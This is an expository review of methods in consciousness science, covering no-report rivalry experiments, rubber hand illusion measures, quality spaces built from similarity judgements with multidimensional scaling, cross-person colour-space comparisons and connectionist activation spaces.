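In *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014) warned against excluding relevant evidence too early, and later recordings supported them. Using electrodes, which are more sensitive than a scanner, Kapoor and colleagues found neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex whose activity tracked what the animals perceived, even though the animals gave no report. Block replies that brain regions are so interconnected that a sensitive enough method might decode almost anything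 from any of them.

In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues wrote that removing the report usually reduces prefrontal activity substantially and leaves sensory activity largely unchanged, but that most no-report studies still link some prefrontal areas to seeing. The evidence therefore supports the claim that reporting adds a great deal of frontal activity, but not the stronger claim that the frontal lobe plays no part in perception.

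### Face cells in monkeys

Nystagmus and pupil size are imperfect signs of experience, because pupils also widen with arousal and surprise, and nystagmus continues in monkeys after a low dose of the anaesthetic ketamine has reduced their awareness. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived...*, therefore replaced the reflex with a simple task. They showed a face to one eye and an object, such as a taco, to the other. Each picture contained a small spot that jumped between four positions, and the viewer had to keep looking at it. Someone who sees the face will generally see only the face's spot and follow it. Six human volunteers did this while pressing keys to report what they saw, and the spot they followed matched their report 93% of the time on average.

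Two macaques that had never learned to report a percept mastered the task within two days. The researchers recorded from two face patches, areas of the inferotemporal cortex where many cells respond more to faces than to other objects. They selected cells that responded differently to the face and the object when each appeared alone. During rivalry, the responses of 200 of 348 such cells in one patch (57%) and 153 of 210 in a more advanced patch (73%) changed with the inferred percept. When the researchers swapped the colours of the pictures and the eyes that received them, most cells' responses still tracked the face.

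The cells changed less during rivalry than when the picture itself changed. Errors in the sign could explain part of this. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second when the monkey sees the face and 10 times when it sees the object. If the sign is wrong on 7% of trials of each kind, the averages become:

- trials labelled "face": 0.93 × 20 + 0.07 × 10 = 19.3
- trials labelled "object": 0.93 × 10 + 0.07 × 20 = 10.7

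The difference falls from 10 to 8.6, although the cell followed the percept perfectly. Hesse and Tsao excluded this explanation by pooling all the rivalry trials without labels. Responses still bunched in the middle, whereas responses to real changes formed two separate groups. Mixed percepts could have the same effect, but in simulations half-and-half mixtures had to fill 50–70% of trials to produce it, and the human volunteers reported no mixture on most trials.

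A further experiment showed that the cells also responded to the picture that the monkey didn't see. The monkey saw picture A while picture B or picture C was present but suppressed. Using the cells' activity, a computer program correctly identified the suppressed picture 74% of the time, compared with 88% when B or C was the picture the monkey saw. The cells that best distinguished the seen pictures also tended to distinguish the suppressed ones. A researcher who decodes a face from this area therefore can't conclude from that alone that the monkey is experiencing a face.

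### Seen and unseen faces

In rivalry the viewer nearly always sees something, and the sign shows which picture it is. Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, tried to infer whether people had seen a stimulus at all. They showed volunteers a faint face, adjusted so that they noticed it about half the time. The face could appear in the corners of the screen or near the centre, and volunteers had to report faces in only one of these sets of positions.

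On trials where volunteers had to report whether they saw a face, seen faces were followed by wider pupils, more blinks and fewer microsaccades (tiny involuntary eye movements). A machine-learning program used these measurements to classify faces as "seen" or "unseen" on trials without a report. In scalp recordings from 65 people, an electrical signal about 200 milliseconds after the face appeared was larger for seen faces, and about equally large with and without a report. Later signals, between roughly 300 and 650 milliseconds, were much larger when people had to report. In brain scans, faces classified as "seen" increased activity in the visual cortex, the thalamus, the midbrain and parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, even without a report.

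Kronemer and colleagues' findings don't directly contradict those of Frässle and colleagues, who compared two kinds of switch between visible patterns. Kronemer and colleagues compared seeing something with missing it, a larger change that may also make a person more alert. Their program could have selected the faces that caused the most arousal, since arousal widens the pupils. The results would then tend to show activity in arousal areas such as the midbrain, whether or not those areas contribute to seeing. The main results largely remained after the researchers excluded changes linked to eye movements, so eye movements alone are less likely to explain them. But nobody can check whether the program classified any particular unreported face correctly, because the volunteers never said whether they had seen it.

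### Tracking rivalry with flicker

Nystagmus requires moving patterns, which can distract people and rule out many pictures researchers might want to use. Laukkonen and colleagues instead showed each eye a checkerboard that flickered at a different rate, for example 14 and 17 times a second. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain rhythms at the same rates, and the rhythm of the picture a person sees tends to be stronger. The researchers combined the signals from 64 electrodes to isolate each rhythm, then estimated the number of switches by counting how often its strength turned from rising to falling or the reverse.

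Across 15 participants, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with the number of switches they reported. That figure may overstate how well the method works. The correlation was only 0.52 in six-minute blocks and 0.19 in one-minute blocks, neither statistically significant. Longer blocks contain more switches, and the researchers had discarded 41 of the 90 blocks, mostly because of noisy signals. Participants who kept more of their long blocks would have more switches, both estimated and reported, which would raise the overall correlation.

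When participants only watched, the estimated number of switches no longer correlated significantly with the number they usually reported (the correlation was 0.3). The estimated number also fell, from an average of 138 to 85, and the rhythms became weaker relative to the background noise. Laukkonen and colleagues suspect that people stopped paying attention, which is known to slow rivalry. This is plausible, but the method could also have worked less well in this condition, and 14 people are too few to rule out a modest correlation. Asking participants what they saw might settle the question, but then they would be reporting again, and probably paying attention again.

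### What an idle viewer does

Block calls another difficulty the "bored monkey" problem. A monkey that watches stripes for hours with nothing to do may start to think about them, for instance that they are now moving up. The brain activity behind this thought would change with the percept, just as the activity behind a report does, so removing the key press would leave much of the original problem in place.

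Duman and colleagues worry that viewers with no task think about the stimulus too little. Their minds wander, and the middle frontal gyrus belongs to a network involved in inward thought. The loss of frontal activity in passive viewing might therefore mean that people had stopped attending to the stimulus. Block thinks daydreaming isn't a problem because it doesn't happen more during one percept than the other. This is right when researchers compare periods of seeing a face with periods of seeing a house, but not when they compare watching with reporting, as Frässle and colleagues did, because people probably daydream more when they only watch.

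This matters for Paßler's proposal to use such experiments to rule out brain activity as a candidate for a neural correlate of consciousness, the minimal activity sufficient for an experience. Researchers would keep the experience the same, change something else, such as the report, and rule out any activity that changed. The reasoning is sound if the experience stays the same, but the drop in estimated switches suggests that, at least in rivalry, removing the report may change the experience too. A demanding task unrelated to the percept, such as following Hesse and Tsao's jumping spots, should reduce both daydreaming and idle thoughts about the stimulus, though it can't guarantee that either stops.

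Block's own solution is a "no-cognition" design, in which the switches give people nothing to think about. The example is *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, in which Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015) showed people dots that moved in different directions in each eye. The dots also changed direction frequently, so a switch from one eye's dots to the other's looked like another of these changes. Conspicuous switches produced extra frontal and parietal activity, but these inconspicuous ones produced almost none.

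According to Duman and colleagues, Phillips and Morales reply that this may show that switches don't start in the frontal lobe, but not that the frontal lobe is uninvolved in people's awareness of them. It is also unclear how much people's experience changed if they can't tell that a switch has happened. Block himself notes that rivalry occurs with invisible stimuli, and even in fruit flies, so a switch in the brain doesn't guarantee a switch in experience. A defender of the design could answer that people saw the dots throughout and only failed to notice that the source had changed.

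The design is also not neutral between theories of consciousness. On some theories, a perception becomes conscious only when it is available for thought, or when the person has a thought about it. An experiment that removed all such processing would then remove the experience as well, so researchers who hold these theories have no reason to accept the result as a test of their view.

### What the signs can reveal

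As Overgaard pointed out, researchers calibrate signs like these against reports, so using them without reports means assuming that they still work when nobody is reporting. Using them in monkeys also means assuming that they work as they do in humans. This second assumption is more reasonable for Hesse and Tsao's method, because their monkeys saw one picture for a median of about seven seconds at a time, close to the eight to ten seconds in humans. But Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues point out that researchers need an interpretation to connect even an eye blink or a button press with an experience, and that different theories supply different interpretations.

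The signs also reveal very little about phenomenal qualities. If a person's eyes drift left, they probably see the stripes moving left. But another person may see the same stripes as paler or blurrier, and their eyes may drift left in the same way. The experimenter uses the sign only to pick one item from a short list drawn up in advance. It can't show how the experiences of different items are alike or different.

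### When a behavioural sign fails

The rubber hand illusion shows that a sign may not match the experience it is supposed to measure. An experimenter hides a volunteer's hand, places a rubber hand in view and strokes both with paintbrushes at the same time. Many people begin to feel the touch on the rubber hand and to feel that this hand is their own. In the control condition, the experimenter strokes the two hands out of time with each other.

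Botvinick and Cohen, who introduced the illusion in 1998, asked people how far they agreed with nine statements. Some described the illusion, such as the feeling that the rubber hand was their own. Others, such as one about their real hand turning "rubbery", helped to identify people who would agree with almost anything. Botvinick and Cohen also asked people to point to where their hidden hand seemed to be, usually by sliding a finger under the table. If somebody points three centimetres towards the rubber hand after matched stroking and one centimetre after mismatched stroking, the "drift" is two centimetres. Researchers took a larger drift to mean a stronger illusion, and some studies measured only behaviour.

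*How to operationalise consciousness* reviews the evidence against using drift to measure the feeling that a hand is one's own. Holmes and colleagues found drift without any change in this feeling. Other researchers found that flat or smaller images of hands weakened the feeling but left the drift unchanged. Rohde and colleagues found equal drift in the illusion and control conditions when they stroked the hands briefly and measured drift repeatedly. This suggests that the usual difference between conditions arises because mismatched stroking reduces drift, not because matched stroking increases it.

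Longo and colleagues' analysis of a longer questionnaire may explain the failure. People's answers about owning the rubber hand formed a separate group from their answers about where their own hand was. Researchers were using pointing to measure ownership, but pointing is in effect a wordless report of location.

Two newer measures of the rubber hand illusion use reaction times, so participants don't have to answer questions about the hand. People normally respond faster to something that appears on their hand than to something in the space nearby. During the illusion they show the same advantage for an artificial hand, but not for hand-shaped objects in control conditions. In the crossmodal congruency task, which Zopf and colleagues applied to the illusion, people respond as quickly as possible to a touch while ignoring a visual distractor. They are slower when the sight and the touch don't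 match. If responses take 450 milliseconds on mismatched trials and 400 on matched ones, the congruency effect is 50 milliseconds. Zopf and colleagues found a congruency effect during the illusion and a smaller one, or none, in the control condition.

With these measures, it is harder than with pointing for people to give the answer they think the experimenter wants. The reaction-time measure also has a clear standard, because researchers know how people respond to their real hands. The congruency effect is harder to interpret, because matched stroking could strengthen the link between sight and touch without producing any feeling of ownership. Both measures need the kind of test that exposed the problem with drift, in which researchers change the feeling of ownership and see whether reaction times change with it. Researchers would still have to ask people whether the feeling had changed.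 In a 2017 experiment, Carruthers and colleagues studied more directly how the hand appears to people. Participants picked the odd one out of three hands, and the researchers used these choices to place a prosthetic hand on a map of similarity.

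## Building a quality space from similarity judgements

When a person picks the odd one out of three hands, their choice shows which two look most alike to them. Eye movements and pupil dilation can't show this. Psychologists have collected similarity judgements like these for over a century, mostly about colour, and use them to build quality spaces.

### Position instead of a name

The word "green" describes an experience poorly because it covers limes, emeralds and army uniforms, and two people can use it for the same leaf even if the leaf looks yellower to one of them. Comparisons describe the experience better because each one rules out more shades. The leaf might look yellower than an emerald, duller than a lime and closer to olive than to turquoise. The philosopher Rosenthal (2023) points out in *Qualities and Consciousness* that people ordinarily describe colours by comparing them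 with others. Another philosopher, Austen Clark, set out the approach in a 1993 book, which is the source for most of the account of quality spaces in *How to operationalise consciousness*.

The best-known quality space is the colour solid. Hue runs around a circle, saturation increases outwards from a grey centre, and lightness increases from bottom to top. Visible wavelengths form a line from about 400 to 700 nanometres, so the circle doesn't come from the physics of light. Kob (2023) explains in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* that purple joins the two ends of the line because it looks similar to both blue and red. The solid is also lopsided, partly because people can see lighter yellows than blues.

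With a quality space, a researcher might be able to locate an experience from a few well-chosen comparisons. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, compares this to a walker finding their position on a map from the angles between three landmarks, but says that nobody yet knows exactly how to do it for experiences.

Some experiences don't belong in the same space. Rosenthal suggests that two qualities belong to the same sense only if a chain of barely distinguishable steps connects them. Red shades into blue through a series of purples, but no such series leads from red to the sound of a trumpet. People will still say which shape goes best with a sound when asked, so consistent answers don't show that the two experiences share a dimension.

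### Ordering experiences and defining them

Structuralism about experience goes further than the modest claim that people can order colours by similarity. It holds that an experience is the kind it is because of its relations to other experiences, and that red has no nature beyond its place among the colours.

Rosenthal defends a theory of this stronger kind, quality space theory. It defines mental qualities as the properties that allow a person to tell stimuli apart, and it identifies each quality by its position in a space built from the smallest differences the person can detect. Rosenthal contrasts this with Block's view that nobody can define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. Quality space theory defines mental qualities without referring to consciousness, so it allows the same qualities to occur in unconscious perception. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore can't treat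 a quality space as evidence of awareness and has to establish awareness separately.

The classic challenge to structuralism is the inverted spectrum, which the philosopher John Locke described in the seventeenth century. Tomatoes might look to one person the way grass looks to another, although both call tomatoes red. If the swap preserved every similarity, no similarity judgement would reveal it. Rosenthal replies that no known quality space is symmetrical, so any swap would disturb some relations. For example, a person whose yellows and blues had changed places would find the lightest strong colours among the blues. Rosenthal adds that a creature with a symmetrical space couldn't tell one side from the other. That seems too strong, because two mirror-image points can be far enough apart for the creature to distinguish them easily. The appeal to asymmetry is more convincing, but it shows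 only that a swap would be detectable. An opponent can accept that and still think that red has a character of its own beyond its relations.

Structuralism also has the awkward consequence that two people whose spaces differ slightly have no quality exactly in common, because on this view the whole space defines each quality. Kob answers that structural similarity comes in degrees, and that differences between people's colour experiences would be a welcome finding. Kob also argues that researchers can use relations to pick out experiences without claiming that the relations make those experiences what they are, much as a postal address identifies a house without being part of it.

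Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, likewise separate the method from the metaphysics. They also distinguish two accounts of how similarity forms part of experience. On the "instantiated relations" account, people experience similarity only between things they are experiencing at the time, such as the red and orange in a sunset. They compare this to a thermometer, where the possible heights of the mercury form an ordered series but a single reading represents only one temperature.

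On the "whole-structure" account, every colour a person could see affects how a single red patch looks, even when the patch is seen alone. On this view, the experience of the patch is like the blue dot on a phone's map, which represents where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen and would represent more on a larger map. The account also implies that a creature that could only ever experience a single flash of light wouldn't experience it as having any particular colour.

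If a person loses the ability to see reds, a blue patch seen on its own should look the same as before on the first account and different on the second. A similarity map can't easily show which account is right, because it records how a person's experiences compare with one another, not whether all of them have changed. Fleming and Shea suggest altering part of the brain's activation space, by stimulation or training, to see whether experiences elsewhere in the space change. Researchers can build quality spaces whichever account is right.

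### Collecting the judgements

The most direct method is to ask people to rate with a number how different two experiences are. In one version, the experimenter shows yellow and blue together and sets their difference at 100. Pairs that the volunteer can't tell apart count as 0, and the volunteer rates every other pair against these standards, giving red and orange perhaps 30. This measures large differences directly, but people find it difficult, and they may not use the numbers evenly. Litwin, Kubik and Longo (2025), in *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement*, cite an experiment in which people judged the Müller-Lyer illusion by several methods. A seven-point scale missed differences between versions of the illusion that people can easily see and that the other methods detected.

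Shorter scales are easier to use. In *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (2026), participants rated pairs of colours on a four-level scale. One experiment showed the patches apart and a second showed them touching, in case the gap affected the comparison. The second experiment also repeated 400 pairs at unpredictable points to check whether people gave the same answer twice.

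Other methods focus on small differences. To find a just noticeable difference, the experimenter shows a volunteer two nearly identical colours and asks whether they are the same or different. Suppose the volunteer says "different" on 10% of trials when two lights are 1 nanometre apart in wavelength, 50% when they are 2 apart and 90% when they are 4 apart. The just noticeable difference is the gap at which the volunteer says "different" half the time, here 2 nanometres. The volunteer only has to judge whether there is a difference, not how big it is.

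A volunteer can also turn a dial to change the colour of one patch until it matches another. People often complain that they can't get an exact match, perhaps because they doubt their ability rather than because the colours still look different. The "minimally distinct border" method avoids this problem by placing the patches edge to edge. The volunteer sees a border between them as long as the colours look different, and adjusts one patch until the border disappears, which is easier to judge with confidence than whether two colours are identical.

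With odd-one-out triads, the volunteer sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. A single choice reveals little, so the experimenter judges how similar two items look from all the triads that contain them both. Fifteen images make 455 possible triads, and each pair of images appears in 13 of them. If the volunteer picks the third image as the odd one out in 12 of those 13, the pair must look very alike, whereas a pair kept together in only two must look quite different. The main drawback is the number of trials, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of items, so 93 colours would make 129,766 triads.

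Litwin and colleagues used a quicker task, in which participants drag pictures around a circular area with a mouse, placing similar ones together and dissimilar ones apart. Each arrangement gives a distance for every pair at once. A flat screen can't show differences along many dimensions, so participants arrange several different subsets, and a computer program combines the results.

Researchers can also infer similarity from how long people take to find something. Kob describes two studies in which participants looked for a picture from one category among masking pictures from another. They found it harder to detect cars among houses than faces among houses, which suggests that cars look more like houses than faces do. Participants never had to think about similarity, so they had little chance to misjudge it. But search could also be slow because two pictures share features that the brain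 processes unconsciously, so search time less clearly measures experience than a triad choice does.

Of these methods, only direct rating needs numbers or verbal labels. In the others, people choose, adjust or arrange things, and they can answer "same" or "different" by pressing one of two keys. Most of the methods still rely on reports, because the person deliberately signals how things look. Search times come closest to avoiding reports, since the person signals only that they have found the target.

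### From a table of distances to a map

Suppose a volunteer's comparisons of four colours put neighbours on the colour circle 1 apart and opposites 1.4 apart. A researcher can record the results in a dissimilarity matrix, a table that gives the distance between every pair of colours.

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Green | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
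| Blue | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns such a table into a map with as few dimensions as the data allow. It places the items so that the distances between them match the numbers in the table as closely as possible.

One dimension is too few here. If red is at 0 on a line and yellow is at 1, green must be at 0 or 2 to be 1 from yellow. Green is then either 0 or 2 from red, when it should be 1.4. The computer can only find a compromise, such as red at 0, yellow at 0.5, green at 1.2 and blue at 1.7. This puts red and blue 1.7 apart, further than any other pair, although the volunteer judged them to be neighbours. The squared errors for the six pairs add up to 1.16.

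In two dimensions, the colours fit the corners of a square with sides of length 1:

- red at (0, 0)
- yellow at (1, 0)
- green at (1, 1)
- blue at (0, 1)

By Pythagoras's theorem, the diagonals are √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, very close to the 1.4 in the table. The squared errors add up to less than 0.001, so there is no reason to add a third dimension. Real judgements are noisier, and extra dimensions nearly always improve the fit a little, so researchers have to decide when the improvement is too small to matter.

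MDS shows how many dimensions are needed to represent the judgements but not what those dimensions are. In the square above, the horizontal axis separates red and blue from yellow and green, which has no obvious meaning. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes one axis run from red to green and the other from yellow to blue. This changes none of the distances, so the judgements support both versions equally and are not evidence that the red-green and yellow-blue axes are the two dimensions of colour experience. Identifying the dimensions takes further analysis, such as checking whether position along an axis follows the measured lightness of the stimuli. With matt coloured chips on a neutral background, researchers usually find hue, saturation and lightness.

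The square also doesn't determine which corner is red. It looks the same after each quarter turn and after reflection, so eight ways of labelling its corners fit the table. Collecting more judgements of the same four colours wouldn't help, as the title of *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) suggests. That paper lists the twelve tones of an octave and a five-by-five grid of stimuli as other symmetrical sets. To recognise red from its relations alone, a researcher needs colours that make the map lopsided, such as a pale yellow with no equally pale blue opposite it.

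### A map of hands

*The conceptual space explanation of the rubber hand illusion* (Carruthers, Gao and colleagues, 2017) applied the same procedure to hands. Participants made odd-one-out choices among 14 images of hands, including their own, and an image of a prosthetic hand. MDS placed the images in a three-dimensional space. The researchers then induced the rubber hand illusion for the prosthetic hand and compared its position in the space with its position in the control condition.

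In the control condition, the prosthetic hand lay relatively far from the centre of the space, because participants often picked it as the odd one out. During the illusion they picked it less often, and it moved significantly closer to the centre. Carruthers and colleagues think people recognise a hand as part of their body by comparing it with a stored prototype, a kind of average hand, and that the centre of the space represents this prototype. On this account, the brain mistakenly matches the prosthetic hand to the prototype during the illusion.

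The result is better evidence about appearance than pointing is, because participants were comparing how the hands looked. It is only indirect evidence that they felt the hand was theirs, since a hand can look more natural without feeling like one's own. Careless answers could also move an unusual item towards the centre. Suppose attentive participants pick the prosthetic hand in 80% of its triads. If the illusion distracted them into guessing half the time, the figure would fall to 57%, even though the hand looked the same. Guessing would also disturb the positions of the other hands, so researchers can test for it by checking whether the rest of the map keeps its shape.

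### Comparing people's colour spaces

Researchers had detailed models of colour space before the recent work on similarity. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) argues that new similarity data are still useful, because they test whether those models hold for different people and can reveal individual differences. It predicts that researchers will learn more from similarity data on taste and smell, where they know much less about how the qualities relate to one another.

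The largest recent comparison comes from Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. They collected online similarity judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, most of whom probably had trouble telling reds from greens. They checked these self-reports with an online version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for numbers made of coloured dots. The colours make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and no participant rated more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled answers from groups of 128 people and built one space for each group.

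The distances correlated at 0.88 between two groups with typical vision, at 0.91 between two colour-blind groups, and at 0.66 between a typical and a colour-blind group. The typical and colour-blind spaces had similar overall shapes, but reds and greens were close together in the colour-blind space and far apart in the typical one.

Kawakita and colleagues also tested whether a computer could match the groups' colour spaces using only the distances between colours, without knowing which colour was which. Between groups with typical colour vision, it matched 51% of colours correctly on average, and between colour-blind groups 57%. Between typical and colour-blind groups, it matched 3.8%, not much above the 1.1% expected by chance. So two spaces can have a fairly high correlation and still differ too much to be matched this way.

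These results don't show that any two individuals see red in the same way, because pooling 128 people averages out their differences. Two groups' averages can agree closely even if the people in each group vary a good deal. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable space for one person would take more than 4,000 judgements, or over five and a half hours at five seconds each. Triads may be more efficient. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers built a separate three-dimensional space for each participant from triads of 58 colours, and used it to predict that person's judgements on items left out when building it.

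The philosopher Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to treating matching structures as evidence that people see the same colours, as some press coverage had done. Kawakita and colleagues are more careful than the coverage, treating a match as necessary for having the same experiences but saying explicitly that it isn't sufficient. Their conjecture that a mismatch implies different experiences is easier to defend, provided the judgements reflect experience accurately. If red and green look similar to one person and very different to another, they must experience at least one of those colours differently.

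In *Comparing color qualia structures through a novel similarity task in young children*, Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues used a simple touch-screen task in which participants judged how similar colours were on a four-level scale. They tested children aged 3 to 12 in Japan and 6 to 8 in China, along with Japanese adults, and found quite similar structures across ages and cultures. Because the youngest children know fewer colour words, this makes it less likely that the shape of adult colour space comes mainly from learning to name colours.

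However, only about half of the three-year-olds completed the task and answered reliably. They may have been the more mature ones, and the others might have produced less adult-like spaces. An older study, *Developmental study of similarity judgments involving dimensions* (1977), compared kindergarten children with third-graders and found much larger age differences for colour than for size or shape. MDS also gave a good fit more often for the older children's judgements. A poor fit could mean that younger children experience colours differently, but it could equally mean that they find it harder to compare colours consistently. The vision scientists Jenny Bosten and Anna Franklin have since questioned whether the judgements in the newer study reveal anything about the qualities of experience, and Moriguchi's group has replied.

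### When similarity is not a distance

On a map, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that similarity judgements can break this rule. Participants thought that North Korea was more like China than China was like North Korea. People might also rate pink as closer to red than red is to pink. If they rate the difference as 30 in one order and 40 in the other, the researcher has to choose one number for the map. This is usually the average, 35, which removes the asymmetry.

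Judgements also depend on context. If most of the colours in an experiment differ in lightness, people may start to pay more attention to lightness and less to hue. Suppose that two colours differ by 3 units in lightness and 4 in hue. Their distance on an ordinary map is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but it is 4 for somebody who attends only to hue and 3 for somebody who attends only to lightness. Kob mentions models that allow for this by giving each dimension an adjustable weight. These models fit the data better, but partly because they have more numbers to adjust, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model. Tversky's findings are less of a problem for comparisons between groups who judged the same colours under the same instructions, because much of the distortion should be the same for both.

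### When small differences don't add up

Just noticeable differences are easy to measure, but researchers must add them together to build a large map, and nobody has shown that a large difference looks as big as the sum of the small ones. If 20 steps lead from red to orange and another 20 from blue to turquoise, the two pairs might not look equally different. Rosenthal acknowledges that the steps are also inconsistent with one another. A person may be unable to tell A from B or B from C, and yet see a difference between A and C. Rosenthal thinks that work by the philosopher Nelson Goodman can resolve this inconsistency. Even if it does, it gives an order of qualities and not necessarily the apparent size of the gaps between them.

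A person may also discriminate more finely than they experience. Rosenthal discusses an experiment by Diana Raffman in which people compared neighbouring patches whose wavelengths increased in steps smaller than a just noticeable difference. When they judged two patches to be the same, they adjusted a disc to match them. Their settings still rose more or less steadily with the wavelengths, so they were responding to differences between patches they had judged to be the same.

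Rosenthal concludes that people register some qualities unconsciously. If so, a map built from fine discriminations would include distinctions that make no difference to how things look. Another possible explanation is that participants noticed slight differences but did not trust them enough to say "different", since answering "same" depends on a criterion, just as answering "unseen" does. Similarity ratings and triads are safer in this respect because they use differences that people can clearly see.

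### Colours outside the laboratory

The familiar three dimensions of colour come mostly from judgements of flat patches on plain backgrounds under standard lighting. Printers and screen manufacturers wanted these results because they need to reproduce colours accurately. More recently, researchers have studied coloured backgrounds, shadows and solid objects, and some of their results suggest that colours in complex scenes need more than three dimensions.

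A white wall in shadow can send the same amount of light to the eye as a grey wall in sunshine, yet people usually see that one is white and dimly lit and the other grey and brightly lit. If they experience both the surface and the light falling on it, a single scale of lightness can't represent the difference. A standard colour solid may therefore accurately describe the experience of looking at paint samples but leave out part of what it is like to look around a room.

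### Knowledge in place of appearance

Quality spaces are supposed to show how similar experiences are, but participants judge stimuli, and they can use anything they know about those stimuli. Someone who has learned the colour wheel might rate orange as close to red without paying much attention to the patches on the screen. Kawakita and colleagues warn that their own data may reflect this kind of knowledge.

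Language models produce similarity structures close to those of people with typical vision when they compare colours identified only by their computer codes. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, the structure from OpenAI's model GPT-4 correlated at 0.67 even with that of colour-blind participants. Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude that the models experience colour. But if a model can produce a good colour space from what it has learned, a well-informed person could do much the same, and their colour space would then be weaker evidence about what they see.

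The colour-blind participants' reds and greens lay close together, which shows that people rely partly on their eyes. Knowledge may also contribute, because somebody who can't tell whether a patch is red or green can't apply what they know about red. The young children are more useful for testing this, because they have had less time to learn facts about colours.

Instructions can reduce the risk that people judge similarity by what they know about the things they are comparing, rather than by how the experiences feel. Litwin and colleagues asked people to arrange pictures of bodily experiences, such as having cold hands or a "dead" hand, and told them to ignore the fact that both pictures showed hands and consider only how the experiences felt. People know much more about faces, emotions or the meanings of thoughts than about plain patches of colour, so the risk is greater for these. Fleming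 and Shea leave open whether judgements in such cases reflect only what the experiences are like.

The hand experiment provides some evidence that appearance can change a map while knowledge stays the same. Participants presumably knew throughout that the prosthetic hand was artificial, yet they picked it as the odd one out less often during the illusion. Their knowledge can't explain that change, although it may be one reason they picked the hand so often without the illusion, and it could have influenced where the hand originally lay on the map.

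## Building an activation space from the activity of a network or a brain

People's knowledge and careless answers can distort a map made from their judgements. A map made from neural activity doesn't use judgements, but it has other errors. In *How to operationalise consciousness*, Carruthers and colleagues took the idea of such a map, called an activation space, from 1980s and 1990s research on artificial neural networks.

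### Units, layers and patterns

This research belonged to connectionism, which explains thinking through the activity of many simple connected units rather than through rules for manipulating symbols. In a typical model, an input layer of units receives numbers that describe a stimulus, a hidden layer transforms them, and an output layer gives the answer. Each unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, compares this activation to the average firing rate of a neuron or group of neurons. Each connection has a weight, which corresponds to the strength of a synapse.

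A hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results and passes the total through a curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.4 and the weights are 2 and −1, the total is 1.2, which the most common curve turns into an activation of 0.77. The activations of all the units in a layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. With three hidden units, the vector has three numbers and marks a point in a three-dimensional space. The same arithmetic applies to a layer of 1,000 units, although nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions.

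The distance between two patterns *a* and *b* across *n* units is

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Suppose three colours produce these patterns in a hidden layer of three units:

- red: (0.9, 0.1, 0.2)
- orange: (0.8, 0.3, 0.2)
- green: (0.1, 0.9, 0.3)

The distance from red to orange is then √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0²) = 0.22, and the distance from red to green is √(0.8² + 0.8² + 0.1²) = 1.14. Orange is 0.93 from green, so it is close to red but slightly nearer to green than red is.

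Networks develop orderly spaces like this through training. The weights start at random, so most of the answers are wrong at first. After each example, a procedure called backpropagation compares the output with the right answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The output layer receives only the hidden pattern, so two shades of red are more likely to get the same answer if their hidden patterns are alike. Training therefore tends to place similar colours together, although nothing in the procedure requires it. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg found this kind of order in NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written letters into speech sounds. Its hidden patterns for vowels lay in one group and those for consonants in another, with the hard "c" close to the "k".

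The distance between two patterns in an activation space depends partly on the task. *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* describes networks that learned to sort eight lines into categories. The researchers first trained the networks only to reproduce the lines, and used the distances between their hidden patterns as a baseline for measuring what category learning changed. A brain's activation space could likewise reflect what an animal has learned to do with colours as well as how they look to it.

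### From meanings to sensations

The philosopher Paul Churchland used activation spaces to explain meaning. He proposed that a concept corresponds to a region of the space around a typical example, or prototype, and that two concepts have similar meanings if their regions are close together. He illustrated the idea with faces arranged along three dimensions, but thought that a person's real space for faces probably has at least twenty.

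Sensations fit the same scheme. Although Churchland was known for doubting that beliefs and other everyday mental categories would survive in a mature science, McCauley (2013) notes in *Brainwork* that Churchland seems to accept a traditional identity theory of sensory qualities, on which they are brain states. If an experience of red is a pattern of activation, its resemblance to an experience of orange could be how close the two patterns are.

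In *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) proposed that every experience is a stable pattern of activation in one of the brain's networks, and that every such pattern is an experience. They call this a vehicle theory because it identifies experience with the physical patterns that carry information, whereas a process theory, such as global workspace theory, explains consciousness by what the brain does with those patterns.

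A pattern is stable when every neuron in the network fires at a constant rate. When a new input arrives, the rates change quickly and then settle. O'Brien and Opie identify unconscious processing with this settling and with the connection weights that control it. They argue that a network has no single pattern that could carry definite content until it settles. On their theory, people can be unconscious in dreamless sleep although their neurons keep firing, because the firing is random and no stable pattern forms. Real networks can settle many times a second, which would be fast enough for experience to seem continuous.

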